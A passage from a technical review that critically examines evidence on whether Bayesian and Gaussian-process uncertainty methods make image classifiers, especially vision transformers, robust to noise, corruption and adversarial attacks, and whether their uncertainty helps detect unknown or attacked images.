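The propagating networks had a similar advantage in segmenting radar images and brain scans. For whole brain tumours, an adversarial attack reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.853 to 0.817 with unVDP and from 0.781 to 0.434 with an ordinary convolutional network.

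*Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Carannante, Dera and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linearization with random sampling at each activation function. On CIFAR-10, a targeted FGSM attack reduced accuracy from 86% to 82% for the paper's convolutional network, to 80% for linearized propagation and to 52% for a dropout network. With Gaussian noise, the three networks reached 85%, 82% and 75%.

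On MNIST, exVDP took 60 times as long per image as an ordinary network, and unVDP took 130 times as long. An ensemble of dozens of ordinary networks could run in that time, but neither paper compares its method with an ensemble, and neither do Karim and Dera.

### How the covariance could make a network robust

Any gain in accuracy on noisy test images must come from training, because both ViTs had finished learning before the noise was added, and under the published propagation rules the label comes from the mean network. Karim and Dera instead credit the covariance with filtering out damaged features, and say that growing uncertainty adjusts the learning process.

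In a more plausible version from the earlier papers, Carannante and colleagues argue that including the covariance in the training loss leads the network to learn "robust" parameters. When a prediction is nearly correct, a smaller output variance lowers this loss, and training can reduce the variance by making the output less sensitive to random changes in the weights. A change in the first layer's weights can shift the activations in much the same way as a change in the pixels, so a network that tolerates one may also tolerate the other.

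The PremiUm-CNN results fit this explanation. In exVDP, the label comes from the mean network, while in unVDP the covariance can affect the mean after every activation function. The two were almost equally accurate under the medium attacks, so most of their advantage over an ordinary network seems to arise in training. However, unVDP was much more accurate than exVDP under the strongest MNIST attack (66.1% against 51.6%).

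The VDP-ResNet results raise more doubt about the role of the covariance. The implementation copies the covariance unchanged past each residual block, so the output variance leaves out the blocks' contribution. VDP-ResNet was still far more robust than the ordinary ResNet, which suggests that an accurate covariance is not essential for robustness.

Dera and colleagues suggest another mechanism, logit squeezing, in which training keeps the logits small. They found that their networks' logits shifted towards lower values as attacks became stronger. But smaller logits alone cannot explain better accuracy, since dividing every logit by ten doesn't change any predicted label. Dera and colleagues also acknowledge that logit squeezing can cause gradient masking.

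To check for gradient masking, they built attacks on an ordinary network with the same architecture and applied them to the propagating networks. They concluded that there was no masking because these black-box attacks generally did less damage than white-box attacks. This conclusion would be convincing only if images that fool the ordinary network usually fool the propagating networks too. Against exVDP, 40 steps of PGD did barely more damage than one step of FGSM, while against the ordinary ResNet they did far more. That difference could reflect real robustness, but uninformative gradients in exVDP would also produce it.

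### Telling an attack from ambient noise

Dera and colleagues also claim that the output covariance can distinguish a targeted attack from random noise. They averaged the absolute covariances between classes over all 10,000 MNIST test images. These averages were close to zero for clean images, and higher but with no pattern for images with Gaussian noise. Under an attack meant to make the model classify every image as a 3, the covariances between 3 and all other digits were high.

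This pattern depends on averaging many attacks with the same target. If the attacker chose a different target for each image, no single digit would stand out in the average. When the target is always 3, an ordinary network would also show that something was wrong, because it would predict far too many 3s. A single attacked 2 has a high covariance between 2 and 3, but so might a badly written digit halfway between them. Dera and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for single images.

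Their variance results are also averages. For exVDP on MNIST, the average variance was about 2.4 at high SNR and at least 5 under adversarial noise at 7.5 dB or below. If individual variances were normally distributed around averages of 2.4 and 5, the AUROC for separating the two groups would be 0.97 with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, but 0.82 with a standard deviation of 2.

### Rising variance or falling confidence

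There is a simpler explanation for why the variance rises. These methods linearize the output softmax, so if the predicted class has probability $p$, its variance is

$$v = [p(1-p)]^2\, V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gap between that class's logit and the probability-weighted average of the other logits. The factor in brackets is tiny when $p$ is near 1 and grows quickly as $p$ falls. The reported variance can therefore rise sharply even if the logits become no more uncertain.

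Carannante and colleagues print the complete output of their convolutional network for three versions of a handwritten 2, so $V$ can be calculated. The last column below is inferred from their numbers.

| Image | Predicted digit | Probability | Reported variance | Implied $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.998 | 0.0013 | 500 |
| Gaussian noise | 2 | 0.983 | 0.046 | 170 |
| Attacked | 3 | 0.820 | 6.82 | 310 |

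The reported variance rises more than 5,000-fold from the clean image to the attacked one, while the uncertainty of the logits falls. The whole increase comes from the drop in softmax confidence from 0.998 to 0.820, which an ordinary network outputs without propagating uncertainty. The linearization also fails here, because it gives a probability a variance of 6.82, and a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

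Bayes-ViT's variance may rise for the same reason, since it extends the same framework and linearizes its softmax functions in the same way, but one digit in a convolutional network is not enough evidence to be sure. Comparing the variance with the top softmax probability on the same images would show whether the variance adds any information. The size of the variance is also hard to interpret because random attention weights like those in Bayes-ViT can make variances grow quickly with depth, as Bergna and colleagues found.

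### A weak baseline and a weak attack

Both ViTs are surprisingly inaccurate on clean MNIST. The ordinary one reaches 88.1% and Bayes-ViT 90.08%, while the ordinary one-layer convolutional network in *PremiUm-CNN* reached 97.7% after four passes through the data. Cinquin's tiny ViT, with two attention blocks, reached 97.9%, so the ordinary ViT here makes more than five times as many errors as a smaller one. Its design or training was probably flawed, and a better-trained baseline might also withstand more noise.

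PGD normally does at least as much damage as FGSM, but in the Bayes-ViT table it does less in 14 of 16 comparisons, and in the other two it does more by only 0.01 and 0.22 points. At a level of 0.05, FGSM reduces the ordinary ViT's accuracy on MNIST to 56.52%, while PGD reduces it only to 80.92%. In *PremiUm-CNN*, PGD does more damage than FGSM, as expected, with the ordinary ResNet's accuracy falling to 56.1% under medium FGSM and 23.3% under medium PGD.

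This suggests that the PGD attack on the ViTs was weak or misconfigured, though Karim and Dera do not say so and give neither its step size nor its number of steps. If it took ten steps of 0.001, for example, no pixel could move by more than 0.01, even with a limit of 0.05. This is roughly consistent with the MNIST results, where the ordinary ViT is 80.92% accurate under PGD at 0.05 and 83.51% accurate under FGSM at 0.01. Gradient masking could also make PGD fail, but a badly chosen step size is a simpler explanation because the ordinary ViT shows the same pattern. Either way, 88.59% accuracy under this attack is not good evidence that Bayes-ViT resists PGD.

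On MNIST, the ordinary ViT loses 2.4 points under FGSM at 0.001, but only another 2.2 when the attack is ten times as large. The first drop is surprisingly large, since a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey step if pixels run from 0 to 1. Many images might lie extremely close to a class boundary, or the clean and attacked images may have been processed slightly differently.

Even a well-run attack would test only one way of fooling the network. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) describes accuracy under attack as a coarse and sometimes misleading measure of robustness, because it depends on which attacks researchers choose. Karim and Dera report no black-box or adaptive attacks, so it is unknown whether an attacker could cause errors while keeping the variance low.

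### How Bayesian the model is

Karim and Dera multiply the KL term, which keeps the weight distribution from collapsing, by 0.00001 on MNIST and by 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST. How small these factors are in effect depends on the rest of the loss. If it sums the log-likelihood over all 60,000 training images, as their formula implies, the standard factor is 1, and their scaling is equivalent to counting each image 100,000 times on MNIST and 1,000 times on Fashion-MNIST. The weight distributions could then be extremely narrow, although the propagated variance also appears in the likelihood and may counteract this.

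If the code instead averages the log-likelihood over images, as is common, the standard factor is 1/60,000, or about 0.000017. The MNIST value would then be close to standard, and the Fashion-MNIST value would be 60 times too large. Karim and Dera don't say which applies. In either case, at most one of the two models uses the standard objective.

The weight decay in the KL term can also make a network more robust, even if the network doesn't estimate uncertainty. Karim and Dera do not say whether the ordinary ViT had weight decay or which loss it used. A fair control would be an ordinary ViT with the same penalty on large weights, tuned equally well. They also report only one result for each condition and do not show how much results vary between training runs.

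### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated the Bayes-ViT experiment. Karim and Dera presented the model again in a symposium poster, *Robust Transformer Neural Network for Computer Vision Applications*, but the accuracy figures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are unchanged.

Other members of the PremiUm-CNN team have propagated more than a mean and a covariance. In *BaSIS-Net*, Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2024) represent the weight distribution by a set of weighted samples, so the distribution need not be Gaussian. They also propose that a useful uncertainty measure should increase steadily with the noise level or the severity of an attack. This is a stricter version of the test that Bayes-ViT passed, but it still doesn't measure how well the uncertainty identifies individual errors.

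Epifano, Duong and colleagues (2024) wrote the closest follow-up on vision transformers, *Efficient Scaling of Bayesian Neural Networks*, which shares a co-author with *PremiUm-CNN*. They kept only the variances, because propagating full covariances through a small convolutional network on MNIST took about ten times the training time and memory of an ordinary network. They trained a small ViT on MNIST and a larger one on ImageNet, and report that the output variance of both follows the expected pattern as Gaussian noise increases. The ImageNet model reached only 45% accuracy on its training images, which they attribute to limited computing resources.

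Epifano and colleagues' convolutional results also suggest that propagation may not be the main source of robustness. On MNIST images with very strong Gaussian noise (an SNR of −6 dB), both propagation methods were significantly more accurate than an ordinary network, and so was Bayes by Backprop, which samples its weights and propagates no variance. The weight of the KL term had the largest effect on their models. When this weight was too small, the networks overfitted, lost their robustness to noise and effectively became deterministic. They did not test adversarial attacks.

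## Random noise and image corruption

Karim and Dera tested Bayes-ViT on only one kind of random corruption, Gaussian noise. Researchers usually measure robustness on standard sets of corrupted photographs, which cover many kinds. On these sets, several Bayesian and Gaussian-process (GP) methods reduce the calibration error of small transformers. However, the methods with the lowest calibration error are not always good at detecting images from unknown classes.

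### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. The full version of CIFAR-10-C has 19 corruptions in four families.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Speckle, Gaussian noise, impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels), shot noise (as in low light) |
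| Blur | Motion blur, zoom blur, Gaussian blur, poor focus, frosted glass |
| Weather | Fog, snow, frost, spattered droplets, changed brightness |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation, altered contrast or saturation, elastic distortion |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 95 corrupted versions of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, all with their original labels. Researchers train their models on clean images and test them on the corrupted ones without retraining. They should also fit temperatures and similar calibration corrections on clean images, because users rarely know in advance how a sensor will fail.

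Most studies report averages over all the corruptions, which can hide the fact that a method works well on fog but fails on noise. Some studies use 19 corruptions and others 15, so their averages are not directly comparable.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that an adversarial defence that attackers had bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations. A network can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still be easy to attack.

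### GP attention at five severities

Mahfoozi and colleagues tested their small ViTs, which have five blocks and no pretraining, on all 95 corrupted sets. The table shows accuracy in percent, followed by expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the 19 corruptions and five training runs.

| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
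| Ordinary transformer | 71.5 / 0.065 | 68.1 / 0.079 | 63.7 / 0.106 | 60.5 / 0.131 | 56.4 / 0.164 | 50.3 / 0.209 |
| SNGP | 72.7 / 0.063 | 69.3 / 0.080 | 64.7 / 0.107 | 61.3 / 0.132 | 57.2 / 0.163 | 50.8 / 0.207 |
| SGPA | 66.5 / 0.025 | 61.3 / 0.055 | 55.6 / 0.090 | 53.0 / 0.104 | 49.5 / 0.130 | 44.1 / 0.161 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7 / 0.066 | 66.4 / 0.080 | 61.6 / 0.108 | 58.8 / 0.128 | 54.8 / 0.157 | 49.0 / 0.197 |
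| RFF-GPA | 75.9 / 0.046 | 70.2 / 0.047 | 65.3 / 0.074 | 62.0 / 0.094 | 57.6 / 0.123 | 51.4 / 0.160 |

Every method's calibration gets worse as severity increases. At severity 5, RFF-GPA and SGPA have almost the same ECE, but SGPA is seven points less accurate. It also has the worst negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the five methods, 1.77, compared with 1.72 for the ordinary transformer and 1.61 for RFF-GPA. SNGP's ECE stays within 0.002 of the ordinary transformer's at every severity.

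RFF-GPA's accuracy lead over the ordinary transformer shrinks from 4.4 points on clean images to 1.1 at severity 5, while its advantage in ECE grows from 0.019 to 0.049. If all the miscalibration is overconfidence, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. On that assumption, the ordinary transformer's confidence falls from about 78% on clean images to 71% at severity 5, a third as much as its accuracy falls. RFF-GPA's confidence falls from about 80% to 67%, roughly half as much as its accuracy, which still leaves it far too confident.

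The corruption results omit two important baselines, temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout, which Mahfoozi and colleagues tested on clean images. In *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026), a temperature fitted on clean CIFAR-100 images reduced the ECE of a convolutional Wide-ResNet from 0.288 to 0.225 at corruption severity 5, although results varied considerably between runs. That reduction is larger than the one RFF-GPA achieved, but the dataset and architecture were different.

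### Noise on part of an image

GP attention also gives a variance for each token, which could show where an image is damaged. Mahfoozi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird, covering part of the bird in one version and a matching area of the background in the other. They compared the variances in the last attention layer before and after adding the noise, averaging over four heads and 30 passes. Each pair of passes used the same random features so that random differences would not obscure the effect.

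The variance rose mainly around the noisy patches in both versions, and the model still recognised the bird. This is expected from the variance formula if noise makes a few tokens unlike the rest of the image. Noise that covers the whole image is different, because all the patches change together and may still resemble one another. The demonstration uses one picture and gives no detection rate, so it is unclear whether the variance could reliably locate damage.

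### DIRECTOR and simpler Bayesian methods

Dao and colleagues tested seven-layer ViTs on CIFAR-10-C with 15 corruptions. The results are averages over all five severities and five runs. The last column shows how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 69.7% | 24.3% | 2.36 | 0.789 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.7% | 19.6% | 1.85 | 0.791 |
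| Last-layer Laplace | 69.6% | 17.5% | 1.28 | 0.793 |
| SGPA | 57.7% | 12.5% | 1.36 | 0.748 |
| KEP-SVGP in all layers | 59.6% | 21.8% | 1.72 | 0.756 |
| DIRECTOR, from the ordinary ViT | 68.9% | 22.3% | 1.77 | 0.792 |
| DIRECTOR, from KEP-SVGP in all layers | 68.1% | 22.2% | 1.77 | 0.791 |

On corrupted images, DIRECTOR reduced the ordinary ViT's ECE by two points but slightly lowered its accuracy, whereas on clean images it had raised accuracy by almost two points. DIRECTOR helped KEP-SVGP more, raising its accuracy on corrupted images by 8.5 points with little change in ECE.

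Last-layer Laplace gave the best overall result. It reduced the ECE by almost seven points and nearly halved the NLL without losing accuracy. SGPA had a lower ECE than Laplace, but it was 12 points less accurate and its NLL was slightly worse.

None of these methods made the ViT's confidence much better at separating its errors from its correct predictions. The AUROC is about 0.79 for the ordinary ViT, dropout, Laplace and DIRECTOR, and lower for SGPA and KEP-SVGP. A user who rejects the least confident images would therefore gain little from the better calibration.

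Dao and colleagues excluded temperature scaling from this test because they consider it a method for clean data. That gives reason to expect poor results but doesn't justify leaving it out. On clean images, it had reduced the ordinary ViT's ECE to 9.2%, close to last-layer Laplace's 8.2%.

### Large pretrained ViTs

Results from these small networks may not carry over to the pretrained ViTs that people use. *Plex* (2022) was an early attempt to make large pretrained models more reliable by extending them. Ziomek and colleagues report newer results for ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They fitted every correction on clean held-out images and averaged over three runs.

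| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.84 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 3.27 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.79 | 3.24 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.113 | 1.06 | 9.60 |
| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.74 | 3.28 |

Before temperature scaling, this ViT was better calibrated on badly corrupted images than on clean ones, probably because it was underconfident on clean images. Corruption would then have brought its accuracy closer to its confidence by reducing accuracy more. Temperature scaling raised its ECE on corrupted images from 0.028 to 0.101, probably because it sharpened the probabilities to correct the underconfidence on clean images and so made the network overconfident on corrupted ones. The small transformers were overconfident from the start, so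 temperature scaling would probably have softened their probabilities and improved their calibration under corruption.

Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible increasing function to the probabilities, did even worse. Its NLL on corrupted images was 9.60, higher than the 6.91 obtained by assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes.

TrustMix, the method that Ziomek and colleagues propose, measures the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the training data. A small network turns this distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1, which can only fall as the distance grows. TrustMix then mixes the ViT's rescaled logits with a fallback distribution, whose mean and variance come from the logits on training images:

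$$\text{prediction} = \text{weight} \times \text{ViT} + (1 - \text{weight}) \times \text{fallback}.$$

TrustMix's mixture resembles the one that Liu and colleagues derived for images of uncertain familiarity, but it mixes logits instead of probabilities. When Ziomek and colleagues mixed the probabilities with a uniform distribution, performance on clean images was much worse.

TrustMix can be fitted without corrupted images because some clean images are already unusual. Removing the held-out set's most distant images hurt performance on shifted data more than removing the same number at random. For ViT-Base, distance and NLL had a rank correlation of 0.39, so predictions tended to be worse for more distant images.

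TrustMix improved calibration on clean images, but on corrupted images it was about as well calibrated as the uncorrected ViT, and its NLL was no better. It uses a single network with fixed weights, which makes it a strong deterministic baseline. However, Ziomek and colleagues did not compare it with an ensemble or a Bayesian ViT on corrupted images.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests both kinds of method on pretrained encoders, using satellite images with simulated clouds. The encoders were frozen, and the averages combine transformers with other architectures. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. Deep ensembles helped somewhat but required several times the computation. A sparse GP classifier on the frozen features had comparable accuracy and was the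 least overconfident method under shift, but its ECE on clean images was higher.

Milder changes may do little harm to calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images by up to 50% in either direction. A ViT was consistently better calibrated than a ResNet on a kernel-based measure, and brightness barely affected either network's score. On a second kernel-based measure, which also reacts to changes in the mix of predictions, which network scored better depended on the brightness level, so the choice of metric can change which architecture looks better.

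Overall, Bayesian methods improve calibration on corrupted images compared with an uncorrected, overconfident softmax. Last-layer Laplace has the best evidence on small ViTs because it kept the ordinary network's accuracy. There is no good evidence that Bayesian methods beat a well-chosen deterministic correction on a large ViT. Testing that would require running Laplace, an ensemble, temperature scaling and TrustMix on the same pretrained network.

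### Detecting unknown classes

Dao and colleagues also tested whether their CIFAR-10 models could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 and LSUN (photographs of scenes). The table shows the AUROC for this task.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.895 | 0.773 | 0.908 |
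| SGPA | 0.616 | 0.734 | 0.673 |
| KEP-SVGP in all layers | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| DIRECTOR, from the ordinary ViT | 0.832 | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| DIRECTOR, from KEP-SVGP in two layers | 0.921 | 0.794 | 0.914 |

SGPA had the lowest ECE on corrupted images but was the worst detector on all three datasets. On house numbers, its detection was not far above chance. The best results came from DIRECTOR when it started from a ViT with KEP-SVGP in its last two layers. Starting from an ordinary ViT, DIRECTOR improved detection only for CIFAR-100.

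Many of these differences are uncertain. For house numbers, the reported errors are 0.085 for the ordinary ViT and 0.109 for DIRECTOR from the same network, both larger than the gap between the two methods' results. The CIFAR-100 results vary much less, so DIRECTOR's small gains there are more convincing. Dao and colleagues also report identical results and errors for Monte Carlo dropout and the ordinary ViT. This suggests that the numbers were copied by mistake or that dropout was switched off, so the dropout results are not usable.

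The detection scores came from the final class probabilities, using either the top probability or the entropy, not from the variances inside the GP attention layers. SGPA's variance might detect unfamiliar images better than its softmax does, but this test did not measure that.

### How a better-calibrated network can be a worse detector

ECE compares confidence with accuracy on images of known classes. Detecting unknown classes depends on whether their images get lower confidence than images of known classes, which ECE does not measure.

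Suppose network A gives every familiar image a confidence of 0.95 and is right 85% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10. It gives 70% of unfamiliar images a confidence of 0.6 and the rest 0.95. A random unfamiliar image then has lower confidence than a familiar one 70% of the time and ties 30% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Network B gives every familiar image a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero. It gives 20% of unfamiliar images a confidence of 0.6 and the other 80% a confidence of 0.75, so its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60. Network B is less accurate and detects fewer unfamiliar images, yet it is perfectly calibrated on familiar ones.

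SGPA may have a similar problem, since it had a much lower ECE than the ordinary ViT on clean CIFAR-10 images but was also less accurate. If a network often assigns low confidence to familiar images, its confidence can fall less on unfamiliar ones.

SNGP barely changed calibration on CIFAR-10-C, but it made Ye and colleagues' small transformer better at detecting house numbers. Its sensitivity to distance from the training data can help with detection, even if it does little for corrupted images that stay close to that data.

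### Ensembles of ViT-Base

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained three ViT-Base networks on ImageNet, each pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and combined them into an ensemble. In the table, "far" classes are clearly different from those in ImageNet, and "near" classes are more similar. The ECE values are labeled as percentages in the original, but they appear to be fractions.

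| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 5% risk | AUROC, far | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ViT | 80.7% | 0.01 | 64.2% | 0.908 | 0.780 |
| One ViT, temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.01 | 64.2% | 0.904 | 0.777 |
| Ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.03 | 67.6% | 0.921 | 0.788 |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 82.2% | 0.01 | 67.9% | 0.912 | 0.780 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.2% | 0.01 | 62.0% | 0.898 | 0.764 |

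The ensemble was more accurate than a single ViT and could classify more images at a 5% error rate, but its ECE was higher. This fits the mixed evidence Roschewitz and colleagues describe on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. The packed ensemble, which uses less compute by fitting several small networks into one, did worse than a single ViT on every measure except ECE.

Temperature scaling restored the ensemble's calibration but removed about two thirds of its detection gain on far classes and nearly all of it on near classes. This is probably because averaging had made the ensemble underconfident, so the fitted temperature sharpened its probabilities. Sharpening can change how images rank by confidence, and here it moved the unknown ones up slightly.

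Bayesian methods and ensembles do not consistently improve the detection of unknown classes. Last-layer Laplace and the three-network ensemble each raised AUROC by about one to two points, while SGPA and KEP-SVGP in all layers lowered it. To justify using several networks, an ensemble should also outperform Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis distance, which needs only one pretrained ViT.

One system can handle both calibration and detection by computing two scores. It can use the ensemble's original probabilities, or a feature distance, to reject unfamiliar images, and report temperature-scaled confidence for the images it accepts. The rejection threshold and the temperature need separate checks on corrupted images.

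## Using uncertainty to detect adversarial images

Adversarial images are harder to reject than images of unknown classes, because an attacker can choose them so that neither a person nor the network detects anything unusual. Many researchers still expected Bayesian networks to flag them, and several early experiments seemed to support this. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, and much of it has not held up under stronger attacks.

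### The off-data hypothesis

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. According to the off-data hypothesis, an attack pushes an image out of this part into a region where training never constrained the network. Networks drawn from a posterior agree near the training data because they all fit it. Outside that region, their predictions should diverge, which should raise the epistemic uncertainty. A detector based on this effect would need no examples of attacks and might also catch new kinds of attack.

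Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why a detector of adversarial images should use mutual information instead of entropy. A natural image of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy, but its mutual information is low because the sampled networks all split their probability between the two digits in a similar way.

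One experiment tested a dropout network on pairs of MNIST digits blended in two ways. Blending their compressed codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, produced plausible intermediate digits, while blending their pixels produced something like a double exposure. Entropy rose along both paths from one digit to the other, but mutual information stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits and peaked for the double exposures. Mutual information can therefore be used to detect at least some unnatural images.

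Earlier detectors often used the variance of the sampled probabilities, which Smith and Gal show is nearly the same measure as mutual information. The variance summed over the classes is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. If two networks assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the summed variance is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.368.

The hypothesis has a mathematical weakness, which Smith and Gal also point out. Since the expected entropy cannot be negative, mutual information can never exceed the total entropy:

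$$I(y;\theta) \le H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr).$$

If an attack makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong, that prediction has low entropy, so the epistemic uncertainty is also low. Uncertainty can therefore help detect adversarial images only if it is hard to find an image that fools nearly all the sampled networks at once.

Researchers disagreed early about whether uncertainty estimates can reveal adversarial images. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, observed that Bayesian networks were uncertain about attacked images, much as they were about images with Gaussian noise. According to Feng and colleagues, that study used only weak FGSM attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties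 these methods relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial images. Smith and Gal describe one of the ten, which used dropout uncertainty, as a partial exception to the general failure, while Feng and colleagues count it as broken.

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked a Gaussian process (GP) classifier, whose uncertainty is smoother than a Bayesian neural network's and so easier to follow with gradients. They found inputs that the classifier got wrong even though both its confidence and its uncertainty looked normal.

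### Cats, dogs and dropout

Smith and Gal moved from handwritten digits to photographs of cats and dogs. They took a convolutional ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, put dropout before a new last layer, and averaged 20 passes, so the features stayed the same in every pass and only the last layer varied. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and Gaussian-noised ones. The table shows its AUROC for attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 5 of 255 steps. BIM is a many-step attack closely related to PGD, and MIM is BIM with momentum.

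| Attack | Ordinary network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| MIM | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Only mutual information did better than chance. Smith and Gal took this as support for the hypothesis, though they did not consider dropout alone a convincing defence. In their maps of MNIST, the dropout network was also confident about some meaningless images. A small ensemble of dropout networks had fewer of these blind spots.

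The results are odd even at face value. An AUROC of 0.071 means that attacked images almost always had lower entropy than the others. Flagging the images the network was most confident about would have given an AUROC of 0.929, much better than using mutual information. That rule would be easy to evade, since an attacker could stop as soon as the network's confidence reached a normal level. BIM also changed the label of 90% of images with dropout and only 76% without it, although Smith and Gal write that dropout made the network harder to attack.

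### The vanishing-gradient theory

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) examines whether Bayesian averaging prevents attacks from succeeding at all. It also treats images as lying on a thin surface within a larger space. A network that fits every point on this surface perfectly has zero loss everywhere on it. The loss therefore has no slope along the surface, and any useful attack direction must point away from the surface.

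A two-pixel example shows what averaging does in that direction. Suppose every training image has $x_2 = 0$ and each sampled network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1) + a\,x_2.$$

The data determine $g$ but do not constrain $a$, so if the prior for $a$ is symmetric around zero, the posterior is too. Each network has slope $a$ in the direction of $x_2$, which an attacker can exploit. But every network with slope $a$ has an equally plausible counterpart with slope $-a$, so the average slope is zero. In this example, the attack fails because the averaged prediction does not change with $x_2$, and it can be detected because the disagreement between networks grows in proportion to $x_2$.

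Carbone and colleagues argue that the same cancellation occurs in very wide networks with unlimited data. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) prove this more rigorously in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They assume that the data lie on a flat surface and use the fact that a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. For common kernels, the posterior mean then has no slope perpendicular to that surface at any point on it.

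Their regression experiment with two inputs fits the theory. They compared an ordinary network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method whose samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. With 512 hidden units, the average slope away from the data was 0.123 for the ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise. The slope along the data was above 1 for both.

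The theorem holds only for the exact posterior, which no ViT has. It also describes the gradient only at points on the surface, but PGD often starts from a random nearby point off the surface. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny nonzero gradient can still give a harmful direction. Carbone and colleagues noted this problem and tested real networks because of it.

On MNIST, their HMC network classified 96.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained with Bayes by Backprop reached 93.6% and 93.8%. When they moved every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction, the HMC network's accuracy was only 85.0%. They took this to confirm that the gradients had vanished, but it could equally be a sign of gradient masking, since a working attack should lower accuracy more than random changes of the same size.

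Bortolussi and colleagues later reported less robustness with a different network. PGD failed on 86.4% of MNIST images for HMC, 50.8% for Bayes by Backprop and 33.4% for an ordinary network. HMC was also the most robust under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network. But their HMC network was less accurate on clean images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. Their attacks also still averaged the gradients of the sampled networks.

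### LiBRe: teaching the last layers to disagree

*LiBRe* (Lightweight Bayesian Refinement; Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) relies on more than the posterior. It makes 20 copies of a pretrained network's last few layers (the last residual block in a ResNet-50). During fine-tuning, each training image goes to a randomly chosen copy, which lets the copies diverge. At test time, the shared layers run once and the copies run in parallel. The uncertainty is the variance of the copies' output features.

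LiBRe's fine-tuning also includes a loss term that does not come from Bayes' rule. The term rewards disagreement between the model copies, up to a limit, on training images with uniform random noise added. This noise is meant to cover every possible attack of up to the same size, so LiBRe needs no adversarial images for training.

On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 kept its accuracy (76.2%, compared with 76.1% before). The table shows the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images, with changes of up to 16/255. C&W uses optimisation to search for a small change that fools the model, and DIM randomly transforms the image at each step of the attack.

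| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.628 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.102 | 0.992 | 0.780 | 0.298 |
| Bayes by Backprop, trained with noise | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| LiBRe | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, variance of class probabilities | 0.708 | 0.361 | 0.107 | 0.650 |

LiBRe also had an AUROC of at least 0.98 against attacks built on another network and at least 0.93 in an object detection test.

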